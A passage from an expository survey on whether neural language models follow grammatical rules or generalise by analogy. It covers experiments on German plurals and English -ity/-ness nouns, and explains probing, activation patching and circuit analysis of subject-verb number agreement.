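In English the regular plural is also by far the most common, so a network that merely extends the most frequent pattern can look as if it has learned the rule. German allows a clearer test because the ending proposed as its rule, -s, is rare. About 48% of German nouns take -(e)n, 27% take -e, 17% add no ending, and -er and -s account for about 4% each. Gary Marcus and others argued in 1995 that -s is the rule. It appears on surnames, abbreviations and recent loanwords, and on their account speakers use it whenever a noun resembles nothing they know. They predicted that neural networks would extend a frequent ending instead.

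In *Inflecting when there's no majority*, McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) tested this with 24 invented nouns from the 1995 study. Half rhyme with real German words, as "Bral" does with "Fall", and the other half, such as "Fnöhk", do not. They asked 150 German speakers for the plurals. They also trained a small recurrent network on German nouns 25 times, from different random starting points, and pooled the answers from all the runs. The network gave the correct plural for 88.8% of real nouns that it had not seen in training.

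| Ending | People, rhyming | People, non-rhyming | Network, rhyming | Network, non-rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3% | 44.7% | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| -(e)n | 25.0% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| -er | 17.4% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| -s | 4.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The people did not behave as the 1995 theory predicts. They used -s slightly more for the strange nouns, but still only 6.4% of the time, and -(e)n increased more. The network behaved roughly as Marcus and others had predicted networks would. Among the real nouns in the data that rhyme with the test words, 72.6% take -e, which is close to the network's 68.3%. For test words without rhymes, the network chose -e almost every time, although a learner with no similar words to go on might be expected to vary its answers more. It had acquired something like a default, but with -e instead of the -s that the theory proposes.

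Part of the difference between the people and the network arises because each copy of the network gave only its single best answer, which turns a modest preference for -e into a large majority. The network was also far smaller than a modern language model and learned only noun plurals, so its results are poor evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

Tests of transformers trained on a similar task have not settled the question either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares such models with 107 Spanish speakers, who saw two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. The invented stems alternated between consonants in ways that no real Spanish verb does. According to the paper, the transformers learned the irregular pattern, but none extended it to invented verbs as people do.

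### Invented adjectives: "-ity" or "-ness"

Hofmann and colleagues designed their study to tell rule from analogy directly. English has two competing endings for turning adjectives into nouns, -ity and -ness, as in "sensitivity" and "selfishness". The choice is regular for adjectives in -able, which mostly take -ity, and for those in -ish, which take -ness, but it varies for those in -ive and -ous. The researchers studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with about six billion parameters, because its training text is public. They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four classes, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training text. They took the more probable noun as GPT-J's choice and repeated this with 12 different prompts.

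To interpret the choices, they trained two much simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's own training text. The rule program starts from pairs of words and merges them into more and more general rules, such as "-ity after -tive". It scores each rule by how often it holds, with a penalty if there are few examples, and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new adjective. The analogy program keeps all the words and adds up the support for each ending:

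support for an ending = Σ (similarity of *w* to the new adjective) × (weight of *w*)

The sum runs over every stored adjective *w* whose noun has that ending. The weight is either 1, so that every word counts equally, or the number of times the noun occurs. The researchers tried both weights for both programs.

The rule program and the analogy program can give different answers for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule program picks -ity because "-ity after -tive" is its most reliable rule. The analogy program also picks -ity if it counts each word once, since adjectives in -lative have 88 nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness. If it counts every occurrence, it picks -ness, as GPT-J did, because of close neighbours like "manipulative". In the training text, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26.

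The table gives the share of GPT-J's choices that each program matched. In the terms of this subject, these are fidelity scores.

| Adjectives in | Rule, words | Rule, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

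The programs make identical predictions on the regular classes. Analogy with occurrences fits best on the variable ones. It beats the better rule program by 4.6 percentage points for -ous (about two of the 50 adjectives), which is statistically significant, and by 2.6 points for -ive (about one of 50), which is not.

Hofmann and colleagues call this a much better match, which seems too strong. If each word counts only once, the rule program does better than the analogy program on both variable classes, so the advantage of analogy depends on counting occurrences. No program came close to predicting GPT-J on these adjectives. A perfect score was probably impossible, though, because GPT-J's answer could change with the prompt while each program gave one answer per adjective. The result also applies to only one rule program, and a better one might close a gap of two words.

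### Whether the regular forms come from a rule

Ties on -able and -ish leave room for the mixed theory, with a rule for the regular classes and analogy for the rest. To test this, the researchers turned to real words and looked at adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text. They measured how strongly GPT-J favoured it:

confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that does not)

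GPT-J was more confident in nouns that occur more than 100 times in its training data than in those that occur at most 10 times. This held for all ten classes of adjective examined and with every prompt. The effect was smaller in the more regular classes, where neighbouring words nearly all take the same ending. Analogy predicts this pattern, whereas if a rule produced every noun from an -ish adjective, how often GPT-J had seen a particular noun shouldn't matter. The researchers conclude that GPT-J handles none of the classes by rule.

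There is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns, contrary to the version of the rule theory in which speakers only build them. Its preferences also matched the more common noun for 89.5% of 48,995 adjectives from the training text. But a model that stores familiar nouns could still have a rule for unfamiliar ones. Training a model to predict text should teach it that "selfishness" is a common word, even if it could also have built the word. This is most obvious for four of the 12 prompts that Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) list in a preprint with the same title. These four consist of phrases like "Noun:" and never mention the adjective, so the noun's probability is bound to reflect how common it is. The other eight include the adjective, and the effect of frequency there is harder for a defender of rules to dismiss.

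A comparison with people adds only limited evidence, because the human judgements were inconsistent. Twenty-two English speakers chose between the nouns for the invented adjectives, with only 11 judging each adjective. They agreed hardly more than chance would produce on the -ive and -ous classes, so another 11 could easily have produced different majorities. The analogy program that counts each word once came closest to the majority choices, matching 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J and 44% and 40% for GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise over the words they know, while these models give too much weight to how often each word occurs. The method also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because OpenAI did not release its probabilities and the researchers had to ask it which noun it preferred.

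In the preprint, the analogy program predicted GPT-4's choices only slightly better than the rule program. When the programs counted every occurrence of a word, the analogy program matched 80% of GPT-4's choices for -ous and the rule program matched 76%. For -ive, the figures were 50% and 48%, no better than chance. Both programs did better when they counted every occurrence than when they counted each distinct word once, so the evidence that GPT-4 is sensitive to frequency is stronger than the evidence that it uses analogy.

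### Whether there are rules to extract

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that language doesn't work by rules. If they are right, looking for rules in a language model is a mistake from the start. They use "rule" to mean a general pattern over broad categories such as "noun" that applies whatever the particular words are. They hold that speakers instead know a vast network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. Some constructions are fixed phrases and others have open slots, and all are sensitive to context, similarity and frequency. For instance, the slot in "... ago" normally takes a period of time, but people readily understand "three rest stops" as a length of time in "three rest stops ago".

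They object mainly that rules allow far too much. A rule that permits "Tell him the problem" should also permit "Explain him the problem", which English speakers avoid. Rules also miss a good deal of meaning, since "green card" means more than a card that is green. A model that departs from a rule may therefore be behaving as people do, and researchers should examine how it generalises instead of marking it against rules that its training text also breaks.

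Number agreement is about the hardest case for this argument. "The wugs to the cabinet are" is grammatical whatever a wug is, and no resemblance between "wug" and other nouns could make it ungrammatical. The exceptions, such as "ten dollars is enough" or the British "the committee are", are few, and a grammarian can list most of them. Someone could accept everything Weissweiler and colleagues say about "explain" and green cards and still hold that agreement follows a rule. Weissweiler and colleagues nearly grant this when they allow for "rule-like constructions as a limiting case".

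That reply defends the rule as a correct description of English, but it doesn't establish that a model uses the rule to choose verb forms, because the analogy program would do just as well on a regular pattern. BERT's errors on verbs with one dominant form don't settle the question. An invented verb might distinguish the two accounts better than an invented noun. Neither "gombat" nor "gombats" has any frequency, so a rule should choose between them by the subject alone. Under analogy, the many occurrences of "combat" should still make "gombat" more likely, even after a singular subject.

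## Probes and interventions: where grammatical number is stored and whether it is used

Number agreement is so regular that a rule and an analogy would both lead a model to put "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", so behaviour alone can't easily show which one the model uses. Researchers can also look inside the network. A model that reliably chooses "are" here must represent somewhere in its activations that the subject is plural, whatever method it uses, so the form of that information matters more than its existence. A rule could use a single "plural" variable for every noun and construction, whereas separate habits might represent number differently for each.

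### Building a probe for plural subjects

To build a probe, or small classifier, for "plural subject", a researcher writes a few thousand sentence openings, half with plural subjects. The researcher independently varies whether the second noun is singular or plural, so that "The keys to the cabinet" is as common as "The keys to the cabinets", then runs each opening through the model and saves the activations at one word and one layer. In a transformer, these can come from the residual stream, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a running list of numbers for each token, to which every block of the network adds its output. In the small version of GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers.

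Each saved list *h* gets the label 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The probe is a logistic regression:

P(plural | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The list *w* has one weight for each number in *h*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to make this quantity as small as possible over the *N* examples:

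−(1/*N*) Σ log P(correct label | *h*) + α‖*w*‖²

The first part grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. If a plural subject has activations (1.2, 0.4), the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. If a singular subject has activations (0.1, 0.6), the total is −0.9 and the probability of plural is 0.29. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures only how far the activations lie along that direction.

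The last step is to test the probe on nouns that were absent from its training examples. A probe trained on "keys" and "letters" might only have learned to identify those words, which would not help it classify "lamps". It also matters where in the sentence the probe is applied. In "the keys to the cabinet", a probe applied at "keys" may detect only the word itself, but at "cabinet" the subject is three words back. If the probe still predicts "plural" there, it has detected information that the model carried forward.

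### What a high score can hide

The activations at a word usually contain enough information to identify the word, so a flexible probe trained on many examples can learn almost any labelling of words, including labellings that play no role in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the size of this effect. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise which tag belongs to each word.

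selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with a hidden layer learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

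For number, the control task would give each noun an arbitrary label. A probe could not predict the label of a noun outside its training data better than chance, so testing on held-out nouns already rules out success by memorising labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents selectivity as the check on probes, though the measure has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score is due to the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other experiments in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Since the activations identify the word, they contribute to the control score too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises labels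 that are hard to learn.

Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A model may encode "keys" as plural because a later sentence might need "they" instead of "it", and the verb might depend on a different copy of the information. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) provides some evidence of such unused copies, reporting that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m, a small open model, affect the verb. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues (2022) searched for "functional encodings", which a model uses when it solves the agreement task. They point out that most earlier probing work on number had left open whether the model uses the encodings that probes find. Answering this question requires changing the activations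 and checking whether the verb changes.

### Following and correcting number in a recurrent network

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict grammatical number from the internal states of the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They trained the probes on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, then tested them separately on sentences where the network chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one. The probe for the second layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy when the network chose the right verb and 65% when it chose the wrong one.

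To find where the signal disappeared, they trained a separate probe at each word and tested it at all the other words, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. The attractor lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly when the network succeeded. When it failed, the probes scored below chance on the two words after the attractor, as expected if the activations now reflected the attractor's number. But in the failed sentences, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before the attractor appeared, so part of the problem was that the network had encoded the subject's number badly.

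The researchers then corrected the activations. They stopped the network just after the subject, compared the probe's answer with the correct one, and moved the activations a little in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

new *h* = *h* − 0.5 × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to *h*)

After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered network gave "suggests" a log probability of −5.75 and "suggest" −5.70, so it narrowly preferred the wrong form. With the correction, it preferred "suggests", at −5.69 to −6.44. Accuracy on Gulordava and colleagues' test rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones, which removed a third of the errors on the originals and a sixth on the nonsense. The researchers supplied the correct answer each time, so the method cannot improve a model on sentences whose grammar nobody has checked.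 The improvement is still good evidence that the network uses the information the probe found, because a change along an irrelevant direction should have had little effect on a verb several words later.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) traced number in the same network to single units. A unit is one entry in the network's list of 1,300 activations. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the agreement tests. Only two units had an exceptional effect, one when the subject was plural and the other when it was singular.

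| Opening | Intact network | Without the "plural" unit | Without the "singular" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10%. When the second noun was an attractor, removing the relevant unit brought the network's performance close to chance. When the subject and verb were adjacent, removing either unit barely affected performance, so the network must have another way to handle short distances.

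An LSTM updates the value *C* of each memory cell at every word *t*:

*C*(*t*) = *f* × *C*(*t* − 1) + *i* × (new candidate value)

For each word, the network computes *f* and *i*, both between 0 and 1. In "The boy near the cars greets", the singular unit has a high *i* at "boy", which writes the subject's number into the cell. At "cars", *i* is close to 0 and *f* is close to 1, so the cell keeps its old value. A third value controls when the cell affects the output, and it rises just before the verb.

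Lakretz and colleagues also trained a probe to read the subject's number from all the other units just after the subject, then applied it to later words in sentences with an attractor. Around the second noun, its predictions became consistently wrong because these units now held the number of "cars". They identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. The network thus kept one record of the subject's number and another of the latest noun's number, which would explain why it usually got agreement right but made attraction errors.

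Another unit stayed active while a phrase separated the main subject from its verb, and it connected strongly to the two number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes such syntax units as controlling when the number units store and release their information. This comes close to a procedure for agreement, and the main findings held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the network from other starting points. But transformers, which have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling, have no memory cells or gates of this kind, so they cannot use the same procedure, although the same methods can be used to study them.

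### Activation patching

Setting a unit to zero can produce activations that the network would never compute by itself. Activation patching avoids some of this problem by taking the replacement from another real sentence, as in this example:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save all its activations.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record log P(are) − log P(is).
3. Run "The key to the cabinet" again, but at one layer and one word, replace the activations with those saved from the plural sentence. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
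4. Record the difference again and see how far it has moved towards the value for the plural sentence.

Suppose the difference is 1.10 for "keys" and −1.90 for "key". If patching the word "key" at an early layer raises the difference to 0.80, the patch has restored

(0.80 − (−1.90)) / (1.10 − (−1.90)) = 2.70 / 3.00 = 90%

of the effect of the plural. Repeating this for each word and layer gives a map of where the number is at each stage.

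| Word patched (invented figures) | Early layer | Output of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| key | 90% | 0% |
| cabinet | 2% | 100% |

The last column doesn't depend on the invented figures, because the model predicts the verb only from the final activations at "cabinet". Attention has to carry the number to that position somewhere between the two layers. The patch also transfers every other difference between "keys" and "key", such as word frequency, so a patch from "The letters to the cabinet" would be a stricter test of number.

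*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses patching because it needs no trained probe, and warns that causal methods that require training can overfit. A direction that controls the verb in the sentences used to find it may fail on other kinds of sentence. Corrections based on a probe can overfit too, though Giulianelli and colleagues partly addressed this by testing theirs on a different set of sentences.

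### Two mechanisms in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, patched one neuron at a time in transformers, mainly five sizes of GPT-2. They used 300 openings for each of six constructions. They first measured how much the verb depends on the subject at all, by taking the ratio

*y* = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form)

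and computing how much it grows when the subject changes number while "right" and "wrong" keep their original meanings:

total effect = *y*(after the change) / *y*(before the change) − 1

If "is" is 50 times as probable as "are" after "The key", and "are" is 40 times as probable as "is" after "The keys", the total effect is 50 × 40 − 1 = 1,999. The measured effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. Adverbs between them increased the effect and phrases with another noun reduced it, so the kind of words in between mattered more than the length. Larger models choose the right verb more often, but they did not consistently have larger effects.

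To measure one neuron's contribution, the researchers kept the sentence unchanged and set that neuron to the value it would have had with the other subject. If this doubles *y*, the neuron's indirect effect is 2 − 1 = 1. They found two mechanisms in GPT-2, one of which operated only when subject and verb were adjacent. Of two other transformers, Transformer-XL had the same division, but XLNet used a single mechanism throughout. The neurons that mattered most overlapped between constructions, especially those with similar syntax.

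Lakretz and colleagues had also found that their LSTM treated short and long distances differently. A network that uses two mechanisms for one textbook rule might still store number in the same form in both, but a faithful description of GPT-2 may have to mention distance. The evidence from patching single neurons is limited, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons, each with only a small effect. Finlayson and colleagues also got no consistent results from attention heads, the only components that can move information from one word to another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues have since tested for overlap in newer models, using groups of units, and report that different types of agreement involve the same units.

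### From neurons to directions

A direction in a model's activation space can encode a variable that no single neuron encodes. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) reports that altering the direction for subject number in BERT predictably changed how often the model chose the correct verb form. The encoding appeared at the subject's position in the first layer and moved to the verb's position by the last. When the sentence contained another clue to the subject's number, such as a second verb agreeing with it, the encoding also spread to other words in the middle layers.

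Hao and Linzen argue that the linear encoding of grammatical number in BERT determines the verb form. This is a stronger claim than most earlier work made. Other studies had found that changing such an encoding influences a model's output, but a more complicated representation could still have accounted for most of the model's choice. If Hao and Linzen are right, a researcher can describe this part of the computation with one value per word, its position along the direction that encodes number. However, BERT is an old model that also uses the words after the verb, so a model that processes text from left to right may compute the verb form differently.

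More recently, Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, to find features for "plural" in Pythia-70m. When they removed these features from a plural subject, as in "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs such as "is" and "has". The reverse intervention produced plural verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats the absence of a mark as singular. The results were similar in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

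This affects how to word an extracted rule. "Match the verb to the subject's number" treats singular and plural alike, whereas "use the plural verb if the subject carries a plural mark, and otherwise the singular" makes singular the default. Both rules give the same verb for every ordinary subject, but the second also predicts a singular verb when the model has not encoded the subject's number. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested a plural default for GPT-2, because its preference for the correct verb was always stronger after plural subjects. Both results could be true, since Finlayson and colleagues measured the strength of a preference while Solinsky and Pakhomov removed features, but neither default is settled for language models in general.

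Negative results from interventions also need careful interpretation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. If the verb stays correct, the model may have a second copy of the information in another direction, which a newly trained probe might find.

Besides number, a model needs to track clause boundaries to get agreement right. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the verb "swims" lies outside the relative clause, whose subject is "the parents". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changed only the boundary information in BERT's activations. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, representing the position of "swims" as inside the clause should make a plural verb more likely there. They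 report that BERT models of several sizes did use the boundaries consistently with the grammar. The boundary information they identified from one type of relative clause also carried over to others to a considerable extent, which is hard to explain if BERT processes each type entirely separately.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested whether a network processes the verb's number separately from the subject's. They trained a small BERT to pick the odd one out of four sentences. Three had a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the fourth either the subject or the verb was plural. They then searched the trained network for a set of parameters that could check the subject's number but not the verb's, and another that did the reverse. They generally found such sets, and deleting one damaged its own check more than the other. The separation was more reliable in networks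 that had first been trained on ordinary text. However, these networks were trained specifically for this task, and the researchers had to specify the two checks in advance, so a language model trained only to predict words may be organised differently.

### A general signal for ungrammatical sentences

Two studies from 2026 look beyond number for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones of every kind. Hu and colleagues found that string probability separates them poorly when the sentences don't come in pairs. A common mistake such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table" can be more probable than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty for its lock.

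Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from news text and books by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained a logistic probe on the activations at the end of each sentence to tell the originals from the damaged copies. In six models with one to nine billion parameters, the probe beat string probability on three English test sets, even though the errors there are much subtler than a shuffled sentence. It also worked in other languages without further training. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for string probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, string probability was better in all four models tested.

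Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

θ = (mean for grammatical sentences) − (mean for ungrammatical sentences)

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · *x* is above zero, where *x* is the sentence's centred activation vector. It was fitted on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested on 67 types of English minimal pair. It beat a probe with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points on 13.4% of the types in the smallest model and 94.0% in the largest. In pairs such as "These dogs like" and "These dogs likes", probes found no signal at "dogs", where the two versions are still the same, but did find one at the verb.

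Both studies had to rule out that their probes were only detecting improbable sentences. To do this, Li and Kim fitted their probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should have learned the distinction backwards, but the largest drop in average accuracy in any model was 3.19 percentage points.

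Wang and colleagues compared the probe's scores with string probabilities. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.47, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order. On pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one describes an implausible event, the probe did worse than string probability, as a detector of grammar should. Adding string probability to the probe's input brought no consistent improvement. This test is weak because they could partly recover the probability from the activations, so the probe may already have had access to it.

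Li and Kim checked for other properties that make a sentence sound odd, such as implausibility or falsehood. They computed a direction φ for these in the same way and subtracted it from the grammar direction:

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The new direction θ′ is orthogonal to φ, yet it detected ungrammatical sentences about as well as before. When φ was instead the average of 26 grammar directions from other test sets, the probe could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The directions for different kinds of error must therefore have a good deal in common.

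Together, these controls make overall string probability an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out local surprise, because a probable sentence can still contain one very unexpected word, and the activations might reflect that. The probe's weakness on implausible events counts against this explanation, since those events also involve unexpected words, but neither study tests it directly. The signal in Li and Kim's results is also modest. Even in the five models where it was strongest, successful probes classified only about two thirds of English sentences correctly.

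Both studies show that a probe can read the distinction, but neither changes it to see whether the model then writes differently. Li and Kim acknowledge that they don't know how a model places a sentence on one side of the boundary or the other. The breadth of the signal also makes it less useful for extracting any particular rule. A score that falls for both "The keys to the cabinet is" and a shuffled sentence indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify the verb or its subject.

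### Why a number variable is not yet a rule

The evidence goes further for agreement, because interventions on number change the verb. In several models, researchers have found a variable that the model uses and the words at which the model stores it. We would not expect this if the model had only learned a list of separate habits, particularly where the same direction works for many nouns.

This evidence still doesn't amount to a rule that a person could apply to a new sentence. To use a probe on "The keys that the guard holds", a person must first run the network and collect its activations. By the time the probe reads "plural" at "holds", the network has already identified "keys" rather than "guard" as the main subject, and the probe doesn't show how. A rule would have to explain how the subject is identified, how its number reaches the verb, and what happens when two nouns compete. The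 syntax unit in the LSTM and the clause boundaries in BERT are parts of such an explanation, but they come from different networks.

A model with a number variable could also be using analogy. It could classify "wugs" as plural because the word resembles "bugs", and then treat all plural subjects alike when it predicts the verb. The first step would be analogy, but the second might follow a rule. To find out whether it does, researchers have to trace the variable from the subject to the verb and identify each component that acts on it.

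## Circuits: the path from a plural subject to a plural verb

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that accounts for a given behaviour. In "The keys to the cabinet", a circuit carries number information from "keys" to the end of the phrase. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, say that a circuit for number agreement must register the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form. In the running example, the first of these jobs belongs at "keys" and the other two at "cabinet", the last word before the verb.

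### Heads, neurons and features

The carrying is a job for attention heads. As Solinsky and Pakhomov explain, a head computes three lists of numbers for every word, called a query, a key and a value. At the last word, it multiplies that word's query *q* with the key *k* of each word so far and turns the results into weights that add up to one. Leaving out a scaling constant:

weight of word *i* = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ)

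output = Σ (weight of word *i*) × (value of word *i*)

Suppose that the value is 2 for a plural noun and 0 for any other word, and that the head puts a weight of 0.7 on the first noun and 0.1 on the second. It then outputs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 after "The key to the cabinets". The 1.4 should lead the model to predict "are". The 0.2 slightly favours the wrong verb, and it would be larger if the weights on the two nouns were closer together. In this kind of head, the values encode grammatical number, and the queries and keys determine which noun it comes from.

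Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons that works on one word at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the word's activations. The neuron's own activation is close to zero if the sum is clearly negative, and roughly equal to the sum if it is positive. The neuron adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the running list of numbers for that word. Neurons can therefore detect that a noun is plural, or make a verb form more likely, but only at the word where they are active.

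A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention one in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. It approximates a list of activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

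Each direction *d* is a feature, each *z* is the strength of that feature on the current word, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and the sum, while another constraint keeps nearly every *z* at zero. In one type of autoencoder that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained, only 32 of the thousands of features can be active at once. Training uses no labels for plurals, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

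Accurate reconstruction does not prove that the features mean anything. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders captured 80% to 90% of the variation in most of Pythia-70m's activations, but did about as well on an untrained copy, which has learned no grammar.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues worked with pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which they built from 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. One sentence of each pair is the base. The agreement gap *G* is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms:

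*G* = log P(verb that fits the base) − log P(verb that fits the other sentence)

In the fully trained pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, the average gap over 192 pairs was 3.48 on the base sentences and −3.48 on the others, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

The researchers then tested whether the components were necessary by replacing their activations with averages over many sentences, which removes information about the subject's number. They also tested whether the components were sufficient by inserting the activations from the other sentence of the pair, as in activation patching.

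necessity = (*G* on base − *G* after averaging) / (*G* on base)

sufficiency = (*G* on base − *G* after swapping) / (*G* on base − *G* on other sentence)

With their final circuit, averaging reduced the gap to 0.76 and swapping reversed it to −2.29:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

After averaging, the right verb was only about twice as probable as the wrong one. After swapping, the wrong verb was about ten times as probable as the right one, although the words of the sentence had not changed.

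The term "sufficiency" slightly overstates the result, because the rest of the network keeps running on the base sentence. A score of 83% means that these components can largely override the others, which is a weaker claim than that they can produce the verb choice on their own. Neither score is a fidelity score, because both measure the size of a preference, averaged over many pairs.

### A circuit that shrinks and moves during training

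Yao and colleagues followed pythia-1b and ten copies of the smaller pythia-410m, each started from different random parameters, through 143,000 training steps. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb in both. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular, so they got almost no pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, pythia-1b was correct on 99.0% of pairs and the median copy of pythia-410m on 96.9%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%, and the late errors came in sentences with an attractor.

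The behaviour changed little after step 2,000, but the mechanism changed a great deal. To find the neurons involved, the researchers used relevance patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

score = average of (activation × gradient of *G* with respect to that activation)

The gradient is the rate at which the gap would change if the activation changed slightly. Ordinary gradients are unreliable guides to larger changes, so relevance patching first replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the sentence in question. The scores are still estimates. The researchers used them to rank the neurons, then intervened on the top ones and counted how many they needed, at the subject, to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. These are the results for pythia-1b,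 with layers numbered from 0 to 15:

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head | Score of that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

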